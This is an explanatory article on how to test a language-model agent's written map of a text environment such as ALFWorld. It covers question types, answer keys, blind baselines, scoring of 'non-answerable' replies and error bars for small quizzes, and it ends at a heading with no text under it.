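# Testing an AI agent's map of its environment with questions about locations, affordances, absences and tasks

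## What an agent's map is and what it means to question it

A language-model agent acts in an environment, such as a website, a game or a simulated house, and receives an observation after each action. Most such agents learn about the environment while they work on a task. Some first explore it in a separate phase, trying a few actions and writing down what they find in ordinary text. This text is the agent's map. Its entries describe, for example, where an object is or what opening a cupboard does.

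A map can contain mistakes and gaps. If the environment is simulated, a tester can find them with fairly little effort by questioning the map. A reader (a model that sees only the map, often the same model that wrote it) answers questions about the environment, and the tester compares its answers with an answer key. The key comes from the engine, the simulator that runs the environment and stores its true state. The true state is every fact the engine holds at a given moment, including facts the agent never came across.

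### A household made of text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned 120 simulated rooms into text games, with thirty each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent types commands such as "go to", "open" and "take", and reads a line or two of text in return. Its tasks are chores, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a table. Each room has receptacles, which are surfaces or containers that can hold objects, such as a desk, a drawer or a fridge. The first message of every game names all the receptacles in the room but not what is in them.

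An agent may see little of a room and still complete its task. *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, the project web page by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, gives a short sample episode in full. The task is to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The opening message names fourteen receptacles, including five shelves, three drawers and a safe. The agent goes to the desk, sees ten objects there, picks up an alarm clock, carries it to a side table that has a lamp, uses the lamp and wins. It has visited only two of the fourteen receptacles and never finds out what the safe or the drawers hold, which it doesn't need to know for this task.

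This is partial observation, and it is built into TextWorld, the engine underneath ALFWorld. In *TextWorld*, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) describe a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At turn $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which includes the position and condition of every room, object and player. The agent issues a command $c_t$ and the game moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t, c_{t-1})$, which depends on the current state and the previous command. The observation describes only a small part of the state, and two different states can produce identical text.

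ALFWorld stores its true state as a list of simple statements. An example from Shridhar and colleagues has four: the player is at the microwave, a mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. An agent standing there reads only that the microwave is closed, and it would read the same sentence if the microwave were empty. Once the agent opens the door, the engine replaces "closed" with "open" and the agent reads about the mug in the next message. The agent learns even less from failed commands, since ALFWorld answers "Nothing happens" both to an action that fails and to one that changes nothing.

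### How Map-then-Act produces a map

An agent that starts its task straight away has to discover all this as it works. *MAP* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, May 2026) proposes the Map-then-Act Paradigm, in which the agent learns about its environment before starting the task. This learning takes up the first two of the paradigm's three stages.

The first stage runs once per environment, so it runs once for all of ALFWorld. The model reads a description of the environment and a few hand-made example runs, and uses them to list things worth probing, such as whether commands need exact wording. Then it plays a set of training tasks. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Finally, it condenses all these runs, both successful and failed, into at most fifteen general rules about valid commands, the conditions actions require, and recurring errors. One such rule might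 be that an agent must go to a drawer before opening it. The rules apply to every later task and contain nothing about any particular room.

In the second stage, the agent explores the particular room. The prompt casts it as a scout whose mission is to find out where objects are, try actions on the important ones, and note whatever the later attempt at the task will need, including what is inside containers. Completing the task is explicitly not part of this mission. In ALFWorld, the agent gets ten steps to explore and then fifty for the task. Ten seems to be enough. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of exploration steps on models of three sizes, success rates levelled off beyond ten, and the largest model did well with fewer.

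Exploration can also end before the steps run out if two conditions hold at once. First, the map must have gained no entries for several consecutive steps, meaning that $|M_t| - |M_{t-1}|$ stays at zero, where $|M_t|$ is the number of distinct entries at step $t$. Second, a novelty score for the agent's observations must stay below a threshold. An observation the agent has now met $N$ times scores $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a first sighting scores 1 and a fourth scores 0.5. Both conditions are needed because an agent may keep reaching new places without adding to its map, or keep adding to its map in a place it has already seen.

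Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule on TextCraft, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. Exploration stops there when three steps have passed without a new entry and average novelty over the last five steps is below 0.5, with a cap of fifteen steps. In the episode they plot, it stops at about step thirteen. The same thresholds would rarely matter in ALFWorld, where the ten-step budget probably ends exploration first. An observation's novelty drops below 0.5 only at its fifth appearance, so an agent would have to receive the same one or two messages for most of its ten steps before the rule took effect.

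They also write that the first part of the rule ensures that the map is complete, which is too strong. A run of zeros means only that the agent has stopped adding entries. That will happen when there is nothing left to find, but also when the agent keeps circling the open surfaces and leaves the cupboards shut.

After exploring, the model extracts the map from the record of its actions and observations. For ALFWorld, the map has two parts, a spatial layout and a set of affordances. The layout covers the places the agent can reach, the objects, and how they are positioned relative to each other. An affordance is an action that an object allows, along with the conditions the action needs and the effect it has. For example, a fridge can be opened, which reveals what is inside. The model sees the task instruction during extraction, and the scout is prompted for information relevant to the task,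 so the map is biased towards that task. If an object is missing from the map, the agent may never have seen it, or may have seen it and judged it irrelevant.

In the third stage, the agent attempts the task with the general rules and the map in its prompt. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than ReAct, the usual arrangement in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, when both had the same total number of steps. On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 71.5% of tasks, up from 58.5% with ReAct, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had little room to improve, went from 96.6% to 99.6%. The map mattered more than the rules for the small model, which completed 64.8% of tasks without the rules and 55.0% without the map.

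A better success rate is only indirect evidence that an agent's map is accurate, because the agent can finish a chore involving a mug even if its map is wrong about everything else.

### A flat with two unopened containers

Suppose an agent of this kind explores a small flat that has a kitchen, a bedroom and six receptacles. (ALFWorld's scenes are single rooms and it has no commands for locks, but TextWorld can run games with several rooms, locked containers and keys.)

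| Room | Receptacle | True state | What the agent does | What its map contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | fridge 1 | closed, apple 1 inside | opens it, looks, shuts it again | it opens; apple 1 is inside |
| Kitchen | countertop 1 | mug 1 on it | looks | mug 1 is on it |
| Kitchen | drawer 1 | closed, knife 1 inside | nothing | its name and room |
| Kitchen | microwave 1 | closed, empty | nothing | its name and room |
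| Bedroom | desk 1 | lamp 1 on it | looks | lamp 1 is on it |
| Bedroom | drawer 2 | locked, empty | tries to open it | it is locked |

Every entry in this map is correct, but the map doesn't mark drawer 1 and microwave 1 as unopened. The agent knows their names from the opening message and never opened them. Someone who has only the map cannot tell whether the agent looked inside and found nothing worth noting, or did not look.

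Even a careful agent could produce such a map. If each trip takes one step, as with ALFWorld's "go to" command, a full tour of the flat takes six trips and four attempts to open something. That uses the whole ALFWorld budget of ten steps and leaves none for shutting the fridge again.

### Questions without a second look

The test is offline, meaning that exploration is finished and nobody interacts with the environment any more. An agent in the flat could learn about drawer 1 by walking over and opening it, but the reader must answer using only the text of the map and the question.

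Liu and colleagues used four types of question to test the maps their agents made in ALFWorld. A location question asks where a particular object is, such as apple 1. An affordance question asks about an action that an object allows, such as what happens when the agent opens fridge 1. A negative question asks about something that may be absent, such as whether there is a knife in the bedroom. A task question asks what to do next to reach a given goal, such as which receptacle to visit first to heat a mug.

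A wrong answer to any of these questions can have different causes. Suppose the reader fails to say where knife 1 is. With this map, the cause is the exploration, since the agent never opened the drawer. But the agent might instead have opened the drawer, seen the knife and left it out of the map, or it might have recorded the knife in a line that the reader overlooked. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

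Knowledge of the knife could also be in a fourth place, the model's internal state, which a test of the written map does not examine. This state consists of the activations that the model's network computes as it runs, and it may contain facts about the environment that the model never writes down. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) looked for such facts in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. They trained agents to explore a simulated L-shaped room with coloured objects in it. Then they trained a second network, a decoder, to answer questions from an agent's internal state, such as what colour the chair was, how many blue objects there were, and whether there was a cushion. They kept the decoder's training from changing the agent, so any information the decoder extracted had to be in the agent's state already.

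Such evidence needs careful handling. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a powerful enough decoder may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the model, and that the model may not use the information a decoder can extract. A written map avoids the first problem because nobody has to train anything to read it, though a reader may still add its own guesses about where objects are usually kept. The second problem remains in another form, since an agent can write a good map and then ignore it. Van Duijn and colleagues treat an explicit map as a property of the whole system, meaning the model and the software around it. On this view, a score on map questions measures exploring, note-taking and reading together.

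The vocabulary tends to blur the difference between a map in the head and a written one. Liu and colleagues call their record a "cognitive map", though it is a piece of text. They take the term from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it for a map in a rat's head. He showed in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

The practice of questioning an agent after it has explored predates MAP. *EXCALIBUR* (Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) let agents roam a simulated house for 2,500 steps without a goal, asked them twenty questions, sent them back in now that they knew the questions, and asked again. The agents answered from their internal state. In the hand-built test houses, the best agent got 53.5% right after the first visit, against 49.2% for a model that had only the wording of the questions. People exploring the same houses in virtual reality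 got 63.6%, and 81.3% if they could watch a recording of their own visit while answering, so they had seen and forgotten a good part of what they got wrong. Robotics has a related practice, in which a robot first builds a semantic map, a list of the objects it has detected with their positions and labels, and a language model then answers requests from that list. *Agentic Workflows for Improving Large Language Model Reasoning in Robotic Object-Centered Planning* (Moncada-Ramirez, Matez-Bandera and colleagues, 2025) sorted such requests into descriptive ones (is there a microwave near an oven?), affordance ones (where can a tired person sit?) and negation ones (something to sit on, but not a couch). Without extra rounds of checking, the model it tested did worst on negation. These negation requests rule an object out of the answer, however, rather than ask whether an object is absent. The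 answer key also treated the map's own labels as correct, so a robot was not penalized for mistaking a remote control for a phone. Liu and colleagues take their answers from the engine, so the same mistake would lower the map's score.

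## Writing the questions, the answer key and the score

The test starts from the engine's list of facts about the environment. In the flat with two unopened containers, the facts include that apple 1 is in fridge 1, that mug 1 is on countertop 1 and that drawer 2 is locked. A program can use templates to turn each fact into one or more questions, so nobody has to write them by hand.

### From facts to a score

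Location questions come almost directly from the list. The fact about the apple becomes "Where is apple 1?", and the answer is "fridge 1". Affordance questions also need the engine's rules. To find out what happens when the agent opens fridge 1, the tester can run that command in a copy of the environment and record what changes. Task questions need a planner, a program that finds the shortest series of commands that reaches the goal. The correct first stop is the first place those commands take the agent. If several series are equally short, the first stop in any of them is correct. Negative questions are about facts that are not on the list. The engine's list is complete, so the tester can treat anything missing from it as false, which a reader cannot do with the map.

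If a template only turns facts from the list into yes/no questions, the answer is always yes, and a reader that always says yes gets full marks. The tester also has to ask about places where the object isn't. Automatically generated questions can also be ambiguous. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that explore simulated scenes with a camera, generates its questions and answers from the objects, rooms and geometry that the simulator records. People then inspect each scene to check, for example, which objects count towards a total and how a question defines directions.

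The tester must also specify which moment the questions refer to, because exploring changes the environment. If the agent moves the apple from the fridge to the countertop, the right answer to "Where is the apple?" is "fridge 1" for the start of the exploration and "countertop 1" for the end.

The reader gets the map and one question at a time, in a fresh session that contains nothing else from the exploration. The questions are kept separate because one can reveal the answer to another. A reader that has already seen "What should the agent do with the knife in drawer 1?" can say where the knife is without using the map.

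A program can check answers that are a yes or no, a number or a choice from a list, but its rules need care. The evaluation of *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), a navigation system with a structured memory of places, requires the exact set of labels when a question has several correct ones, and it doesn't accept "true" as the number 1. Free-form answers are harder to check, particularly for locations, because a toaster can be both to the right of the stove and to the left of the fridge. For *OpenEQA* (2024), a test with questions about real homes and offices, Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues collected five acceptable answers for each location question and had a language model grade every response from 1 to 5. On 300 responses, the model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.909 with those of human graders, whose grades correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.93.

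Text environments avoid much of this trouble because every object has a fixed name, such as "countertop 1". But a model can still use different names in its map. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), which tests models that explore simulated buildings, the model makes up its own room labels, such as R1 and R2. The tester matches each label to the true room the model was in most often when it reported that label.

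The last step is to average the results, preferably separately for each question type, because an overall average depends on how many questions of each type the tester wrote. The tester also has to choose between pooling all the questions and averaging the environments' scores. If one environment has 95 questions and another has 35, pooling gives the first almost three times the weight of the second.

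### What is missing from MAP's results

Liu and colleagues broadly followed these steps and computed the share of correct answers for each of the four question types, averaged over all task instances. They report high accuracy for every model on every type and conclude that the map faithfully captures the environment's structure.

That conclusion is hard to assess because Liu and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart without giving the figures in the text. They also leave out the number of questions, the rule for matching answers, any error bars, and the blind baseline, which is the score of a reader that gets the questions but not the map. The May 2026 version of the paper appears to be the only one.

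Liu and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the objects to ask about, which could completely change what the result means. The agent has ten steps to explore, and the sample ALFWorld room described earlier has fourteen receptacles. If the questions covered every object there, no map from ten steps could contain all the answers, and the reader would have to be good at guessing the rest. If they covered only objects the agent had found, high accuracy would mainly mean that the agent had copied down what it saw. Liu and colleagues do limit negative questions to places the agent explored, so they may have limited the other types similarly.

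### Task-to-Quiz

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, January 2026) describes a similar test, called Task-to-Quiz, in far more detail. It was published four months before MAP, and its first author is not the Liu who worked on MAP.

The test uses thirty TextWorld environments, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. An easy environment has three to five rooms and about 35 questions, and a hard one has sixteen to twenty rooms and about 95 questions. In total there are 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. To make getting around harder, 40% of the doors or containers are locked, and useless objects and keys are added as distractors. The agent can still find the keys that open the locks.

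In this test, the agent works through a set of tasks that should take it almost everywhere, rather than exploring freely. A program first lists all the rooms and objects that the agent can reach and creates a candidate task for each, with a series of commands that solves it. It then picks the task whose solution covers the most items on the list, crosses those items off, and repeats until nothing is left. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms, so a task that involves opening a chest ranks above one that only involves walking. Each task runs in a fresh copy of the environment, and all the questions are about the initial state, which is the same in every copy.

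After the tasks, the agent answers five types of question:

- Location questions ask where something is.
- Connectivity questions ask whether the agent can get from one room to another.
- Direction questions ask which way one place lies from another.
- Match questions ask which key fits a lock.
- Property questions ask about states such as locked or open, which the agent may only discover by trying something.

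In Task-to-Quiz, the agent answers from its full history of commands and observations, or from whatever a separate memory system has stored. Task-to-Quiz therefore tests memory in general, and the versions with a memory system come closest to testing a written map.

Its main innovation is how it handles things the agent never saw. Each question comes with prerequisite checks for the minimum the agent must have done to know the answer. For example, the agent must have reached the kitchen to know about an apple there, and must have opened a closed container to know about an object inside. If the agent's history passes all the checks, the key holds the true answer. Otherwise the key for that agent becomes "non-answerable", so the same question can have different correct answers for different agents. The reader is instructed to reply "non-answerable" when it can't answer from what it has.

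In symbols, the key for question $q_j$ is $a_j^* = g(q_j, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{Z})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the agent's history and $g$ is the program that runs the checks. If $\hat a_j$ is the reader's answer, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|} \mathbb{I}(\hat a_j = a_j^*),$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't. A correct "non-answerable" therefore earns as much as a correct fact.

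These are the results, in percent, for the four models without a memory system:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz, all types | Location | Connectivity | Direction | Match | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
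| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but did worst on the quiz, while Qwen3-32B did best despite completing half as many tasks. Property questions were the hardest type for all four models. The models are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current agents.

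Liu, Yuan and colleagues also tested the three open models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, which condense an agent's history into notes and retrieve the relevant ones later. The models scored higher with the full history in seven of the nine comparisons. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 52.41% on the quiz with the full history and 46.21% with Mem0. The two exceptions were both with A-MEM, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score slightly, to 54.55%, and Qwen3-32B's to 60.29%. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suspect that summaries leave out details needed to answer the quiz questions. A written map is also a summary, so it could leave out such details too.

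The paper's main conclusion is that completing tasks in an environment is different from knowing the environment. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score hardly changed. The paper also concludes that agents explore too little, which limits them more than failing to retrieve what they have seen.

### Credit for "non-answerable"

Another possible reason for these results is that the scoring can favour an agent that has seen less. The following analysis of the formula is not a finding of the paper.

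Let $a$ be the share of questions that the agent's history makes answerable. Let $p$ be the reader's accuracy on those questions, and let $q$ be the share of the remaining questions on which it correctly replies "non-answerable". Then

$$\text{score} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q.$$

If $q$ is larger than $p$, the score goes up as $a$ goes down. Suppose a reader gets 60% of the answerable questions right and recognizes 80% of the others as non-answerable. If 80% of the questions are answerable, the reader scores $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 64\%$. If the agent explores much less and only 30% are answerable, the same reader scores 74%. An agent that never left its starting room could get close to 100% by replying "non-answerable" to nearly every question.

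An appendix by Liu, Yuan and colleagues gives some reason to think this helped Qwen3-32B. They split the correct answers into facts and correct replies of "non-answerable", and found that the mix varied a lot between models. On connectivity and direction questions, agents often hadn't visited the relevant places, so models could frequently score by replying "non-answerable". Qwen3-32B's largest leads over GPT-5.1 were on these two types, at 18 and 13 points. On location questions, where agents had usually seen what they needed, it led by less than one point. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the highest quiz score, 60.29%, but completed only 18.30% of its tasks.

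This is suggestive but not conclusive. An agent can visit every room and still fail its tasks, and Qwen3-32B also led by almost eight points on property questions, where models did badly on both answerable and non-answerable questions. We would need the number of answerable questions for each model to be sure.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that too little exploration explains the low scores. If an agent never tries to open a box, the correct answer to "Is the box locked?" becomes "non-answerable", so the agent loses the point only if the reader guesses instead of giving that answer. Non-answerable questions could also explain GLM-4.6's steady quiz scores. A larger environment may make more questions non-answerable, and correct replies to those could make up for facts that the agent missed.

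The simplest remedy is to report $a$, $p$ and $q$ separately. The product $a\,p$ is also useful. It is the share of all questions for which the agent had the evidence and the reader answered correctly. In the example above, it is 48% for the agent that explored more and 18% for the one that explored less.

If the tester ignores answerability and takes the key from the true state alone, a reader loses points for everything the agent didn't see, however good the agent's notes are. That is fair if the tester wants to know how much of the environment the map covers, but the score is a poor measure of whether the agent recorded its observations correctly. *ROAM-Bench* checks both the answer and whether the agent gathered the evidence for it, so that the tester can spot a lucky guess. Deciding what an agent has seen through a camera is harder than checking whether it opened a drawer. *Explore,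 Map, Remember, Decide* uses the simulator's record of which pixels belong to which object, and counts an object as observed once it is visible enough in the image.

### Readers that never saw the environment

A reader can also score well because the environment is ordinary. Apples are often in fridges and knives are often in kitchens, so a language model can answer many questions about a household it has no information about. The blind baseline measures how many questions can be answered this way.

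Majumdar and colleagues included a guessing baseline in OpenEQA, which has 1,636 questions written by people. GPT-4, given only the questions and told to guess, scored 33.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 that includes partial credit. GPT-4V, a version that could also look at up to fifty images from a tour of the place, scored 49.6 on a sample of the questions. People who watched the tour scored 86.8. Guessing alone could have earned about two thirds of GPT-4V's score, but without the baseline a reader might have taken all of it as evidence that the model understood what it saw.

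The most relevant results for written maps come from agents that gave GPT-4 a text description of the objects in a place and their positions. On recorded tours, two methods of making these descriptions scored 36.5 and 38.9, slightly above the blind model's 33.5. When an agent had to explore scanned buildings by itself, the same methods scored 34.4 and 34.2, slightly below blind GPT-4's 35.5 on the same questions. These scores include some blind guesses, because OpenEQA counts a refusal to answer as wrong, and Majumdar and colleagues therefore used the blind model's guess whenever an agent declined. The GPT-4 agents that worked from text descriptions declined up to 55% of the time. Meta's announcement of the test, *OpenEQA* (2024), adds that on spatial questions even the best models did little better than models without images.

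The problem persists in newer models. *Answering Without Arriving* (November 2026) reports on an agent that had to move to where it could see the answer. The agent scored 45.5% without reaching any of its targets, and the blind control scored 45.4%. When the researchers showed the same model what it would have seen along a good route, it scored 57.4%. So the questions did depend on seeing the place, but the agent had collected almost no useful information.

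A test can also leave very little room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning from October, ran GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks with the images and videos removed, and the model's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. The blind model got 67 tasks right on at least one of three tries but only four right on all three, which suggests lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. The wording of a few questions contained clues to the answer. One mentioned a muddy channel and rescue workers, which revealed a good deal about the scene. Repeating the blind run helps to separate answers based on such clues from lucky guesses.

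The blind reader in a map test should be the same model as the map reader and get the same instructions and answer choices, with only the map removed. A quiz that gives credit for "non-answerable" also needs a second comparison with a reader that always gives that answer. That reader's score equals the share of questions that are non-answerable.

### Eight questions about the flat

The flat is small enough to work through a whole test by hand. The questions below include two of each type, and the tester writes the answer key from the flat's true state alone. One reader has the agent's map and treats anything missing from it as absent. The other reader is blind, meaning they have no map and answer from common sense. The tester accepts "the fridge" for fridge 1 and "a kitchen drawer" for drawer 1, since the flat has only one fridge and one kitchen drawer.

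| Type | Question | Answer key | Reader with the map | Blind reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is apple 1? | fridge 1 | fridge 1 ✓ | the fridge ✓ |
| Location | Where is mug 1? | countertop 1 | countertop 1 ✓ | a cupboard ✗ |
| Affordance | What happens when the agent tries to open fridge 1? | it opens | it opens ✓ | it opens ✓ |
| Affordance | What happens when the agent tries to open drawer 2? | it stays shut, because it is locked | it stays shut, because it is locked ✓ | it opens ✗ |
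| Negative | Is there a knife in the kitchen? | yes | no ✗ | yes ✓ |
| Negative | Is there a knife in the bedroom? | no | no ✓ | no ✓ |
| Task | Where should the agent go first to put the apple on the desk? | fridge 1 | fridge 1 ✓ | the fridge ✓ |
| Task | Where should the agent go first to cut the apple? | drawer 1 | fridge 1 ✗ | a kitchen drawer ✓ |

(The agent can hold only one object at a time, so the quickest way to cut the apple is to fetch the knife first and cut the apple where it is.)

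Both readers get six out of eight, but they miss different questions. The map helps with the mug and the locked drawer, which are facts about this flat that common sense gets wrong. It causes an error on the knife question, where common sense happens to be right, because the agent never opened drawer 1 and the reader takes the missing entry to mean that there is no knife. Scores by question type show part of this difference. The map reader gets all the location and affordance questions right and half the negative and task questions, and the blind reader does the reverse.

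If the tester uses answerability, as in Task-to-Quiz, the answer to both knife questions and the question about cutting the apple becomes "non-answerable", because the agent never looked inside drawer 1 or drawer 2. With the same replies as before, the map reader now scores five and the blind reader three. A reader that replies "non-answerable" to everything also scores three. Unlike the old key, the new one distinguishes the map from common sense. The map reader also loses its point for the bedroom knife, where its "no" was right only by luck.

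### Chance and small quizzes

With eight questions, a single answer moves the score by 12.5 points. The usual measure of such uncertainty is the standard error, which for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for a score of six out of eight is about 15 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45% to an impossible 105%. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but eight is a small number of results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 41% to 93%. A score of six out of eight could therefore come from either a poor map or an excellent one.

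Published comparisons sometimes rest on very few questions. *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026) tested memory systems for a simulated robot with twenty questions, each asked three times. On questions that compared distances, one system got nine out of eighteen answers right and another got seven. Those eighteen answers came from only six questions, so a single question could account for the whole gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% accuracy, a tester would need a little over 300 independent questions for each reader. The comparison is more precise if the readers answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how to use the difference between their results on each question, and extends the method from two models to many.

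But questions about one environment aren't independent. In the flat, the map reader missed two questions, both because the agent hadn't opened the drawer. If the agent had used one more step to open it and had noted the knife, the reader would have scored eight out of eight. With ten questions involving the knife, the reader would have missed all ten for the same reason, and the tester would have learned hardly anything more.

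Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a corrected standard error for them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}}.$$

Here $d_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average score on the whole quiz. The added term sums the products of these differences over every pair of questions in the same cluster. If a reader tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel out when results within a cluster are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error. A tester can also estimate the error by resampling. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters at random instead of single questions and measures how much the score varies across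 draws.

If Task-to-Quiz's 1,967 questions were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 1.1 points. But the questions come from thirty environments, with about 66 questions each. A rule of thumb for adjusting for this is Kish's design effect, $1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of questions in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Liu, Yuan and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but even a small value such as 0.05 gives a design effect of about 4.2. The quiz would then be only as informative as 465 independent questions, and the standard error would be 2.3 points. The eight-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B would probably still be too large to attribute to sampling error. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 with its full history and with A-MEM is only 0.3 points, or about six questions, and could easily be due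 to sampling error.

Thirty clusters are also few for the correction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about fifty as the usual minimum, because with fewer clusters the corrected standard error tends to be too small. Writing more questions about the same thirty environments would hardly reduce the standard error. If $\rho$ is 0.05, doubling the questions per environment lowers it only from 2.3 to 2.2 points, while doubling the number of environments lowers it to 1.6.

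## Location questions: where things are

A location question asks for one relation, the place that a named object is in or on at a given time. In the flat, "Where is apple 1?" is answered by completing the statement "apple 1 is in ...". *A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) uses questions of this form. Its simulated building, RoomKG, has 49 rooms and 36 objects, and half of the objects move by themselves. At each of 100 steps, an agent has to complete a statement such as (nightstand, at_location, ?) with the name of a room. The engine checks the answer against the true state before anything moves again.

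### Which place, which object and when

The apple is in fridge 1 and fridge 1 is in the kitchen, so "the kitchen" is also a true answer. It is easier to guess, because a guess between two rooms is right half the time and a guess among six receptacles only one time in six. The tester therefore has to specify the level of detail, for example by asking "Which receptacle is apple 1 in?". The sensible level depends on the environment. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a separate record of object locations that they could query while working. In ALFWorld, queries returned receptacles. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, they returned rooms, plus the container if it was known. In BabyAI, where the agent moves across a grid one square at a time, it could request a map of the grid.

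The correct answer to a location question is where the object is, even if it is inside a closed container. After the agent shuts fridge 1 with the apple inside, it can no longer see the apple, but the correct answer is still fridge 1.

If the flat had two mugs, "Where is the mug?" would have two correct answers. ALFWorld numbers its objects, so the tester can ask about mug 2. But the numbers only distinguish objects of the same kind, and an agent can also get the kind wrong. In one episode that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent without a map mistook a mug for the cup its task required, got stuck in a loop and failed after 37 steps. With a map, the agent went to cup 2 and finished in seven. Listing a cup as a mug is a serious error, but swapping cup 1 and cup 2 does no harm if the task only needs a cup. Both errors lose the same number of points on a location quiz, so it makes sense to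 count them separately.

The last difficulty is that the agent can move objects while it explores, so the answer depends on the moment the question refers to. At that moment the agent may be carrying the object, in which case it isn't in any receptacle. Kumar and colleagues' record allows for this by giving each object's location as a receptacle, the agent's inventory or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the record lacks the object's location, although the engine always has it.

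When objects move by themselves, a map can hold two entries for the same object that were both true when the agent wrote them. Kim and colleagues tested two rule-following programs on RoomKG and deliberately left out language models. One program stored plain facts and picked at random when two of them conflicted. The other also stored when it had added and last used each fact, and used those times to choose between conflicting facts. With ample memory, the first program answered 42.1 of the 100 questions correctly on average, and the second 45.6. The difference is small, partly because a time stamp only shows which entry is newer, and even the newest entry can be out of date.

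### Correct entries and missing entries

A reader can fail a location question because the map puts the object in the wrong place or omits it. Correctness is the share of recorded locations that are right, so it reflects the first error. Coverage is the share of all objects that the map records, so it reflects the second.

The four objects in the flat are the apple, the mug, the lamp and the knife. The agent's map has all of them except the knife, each in the right place, so its correctness is $3/3 = 100\%$ and its coverage is $3/4 = 75\%$. Multiplying the two gives the share of all objects that the map places correctly, which is 75%. Another agent might record all four objects but put the mug on the desk. Its correctness would be 75% and its coverage 100%, so the product would also be 75%. With one location question per object, both maps would get the same score, although the first agent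 needs to explore more and the second needs to record locations more accurately. The eight-question quiz didn't reveal that the knife was missing from the first map, because its two location questions were about the apple and the mug.

Coverage also depends on what the tester counts. The agent in the flat saw three objects and recorded three, so its map covers everything it saw. The gap arose during exploration, when the agent left drawer 1 shut. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures only exploration. For each environment, it lists facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as reachable places, important objects and possible actions, and computes the share that the agent came across. An agent could score 100% on this measure and then omit half of those facts from its map, so to find where information was lost, a tester needs both this score and the share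 of what the agent saw that its map records.

Visiting every room doesn't guarantee that a program knows where things are. Both of Kim and colleagues' programs had visited all 49 rooms by about step 74, and still got fewer than half of the questions right. At the end of a run, the program with time stamps had 16 of the 18 stationary objects in its memory but only 6 of the 18 moving ones. Some of the errors also arose because the questions started at the first step, when the program had seen only one room. Kim and colleagues call the gap between a score of 46 and a perfect 100 the irreducible cost of partial observation. "Irreducible" seems too strong, since the objects move by fixed rules and a program that worked out the rules could predict where some of them had gone.

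Scores for correctness and coverage miss invented objects if the tester generates the questions from the engine's list of objects, because no question will be about an object that the agent made up. A map could include a toaster that doesn't exist and still get full marks for locations. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests models on writing out a graph of objects and the relations between them. It counts missing objects, invented objects, invented relations and reversed relations separately, because a single overall score doesn't show which of these a model gets wrong. A tester can do the same with a written map by checking its entries one by one as well as asking questions.

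### Theory of Space: a map with coordinates

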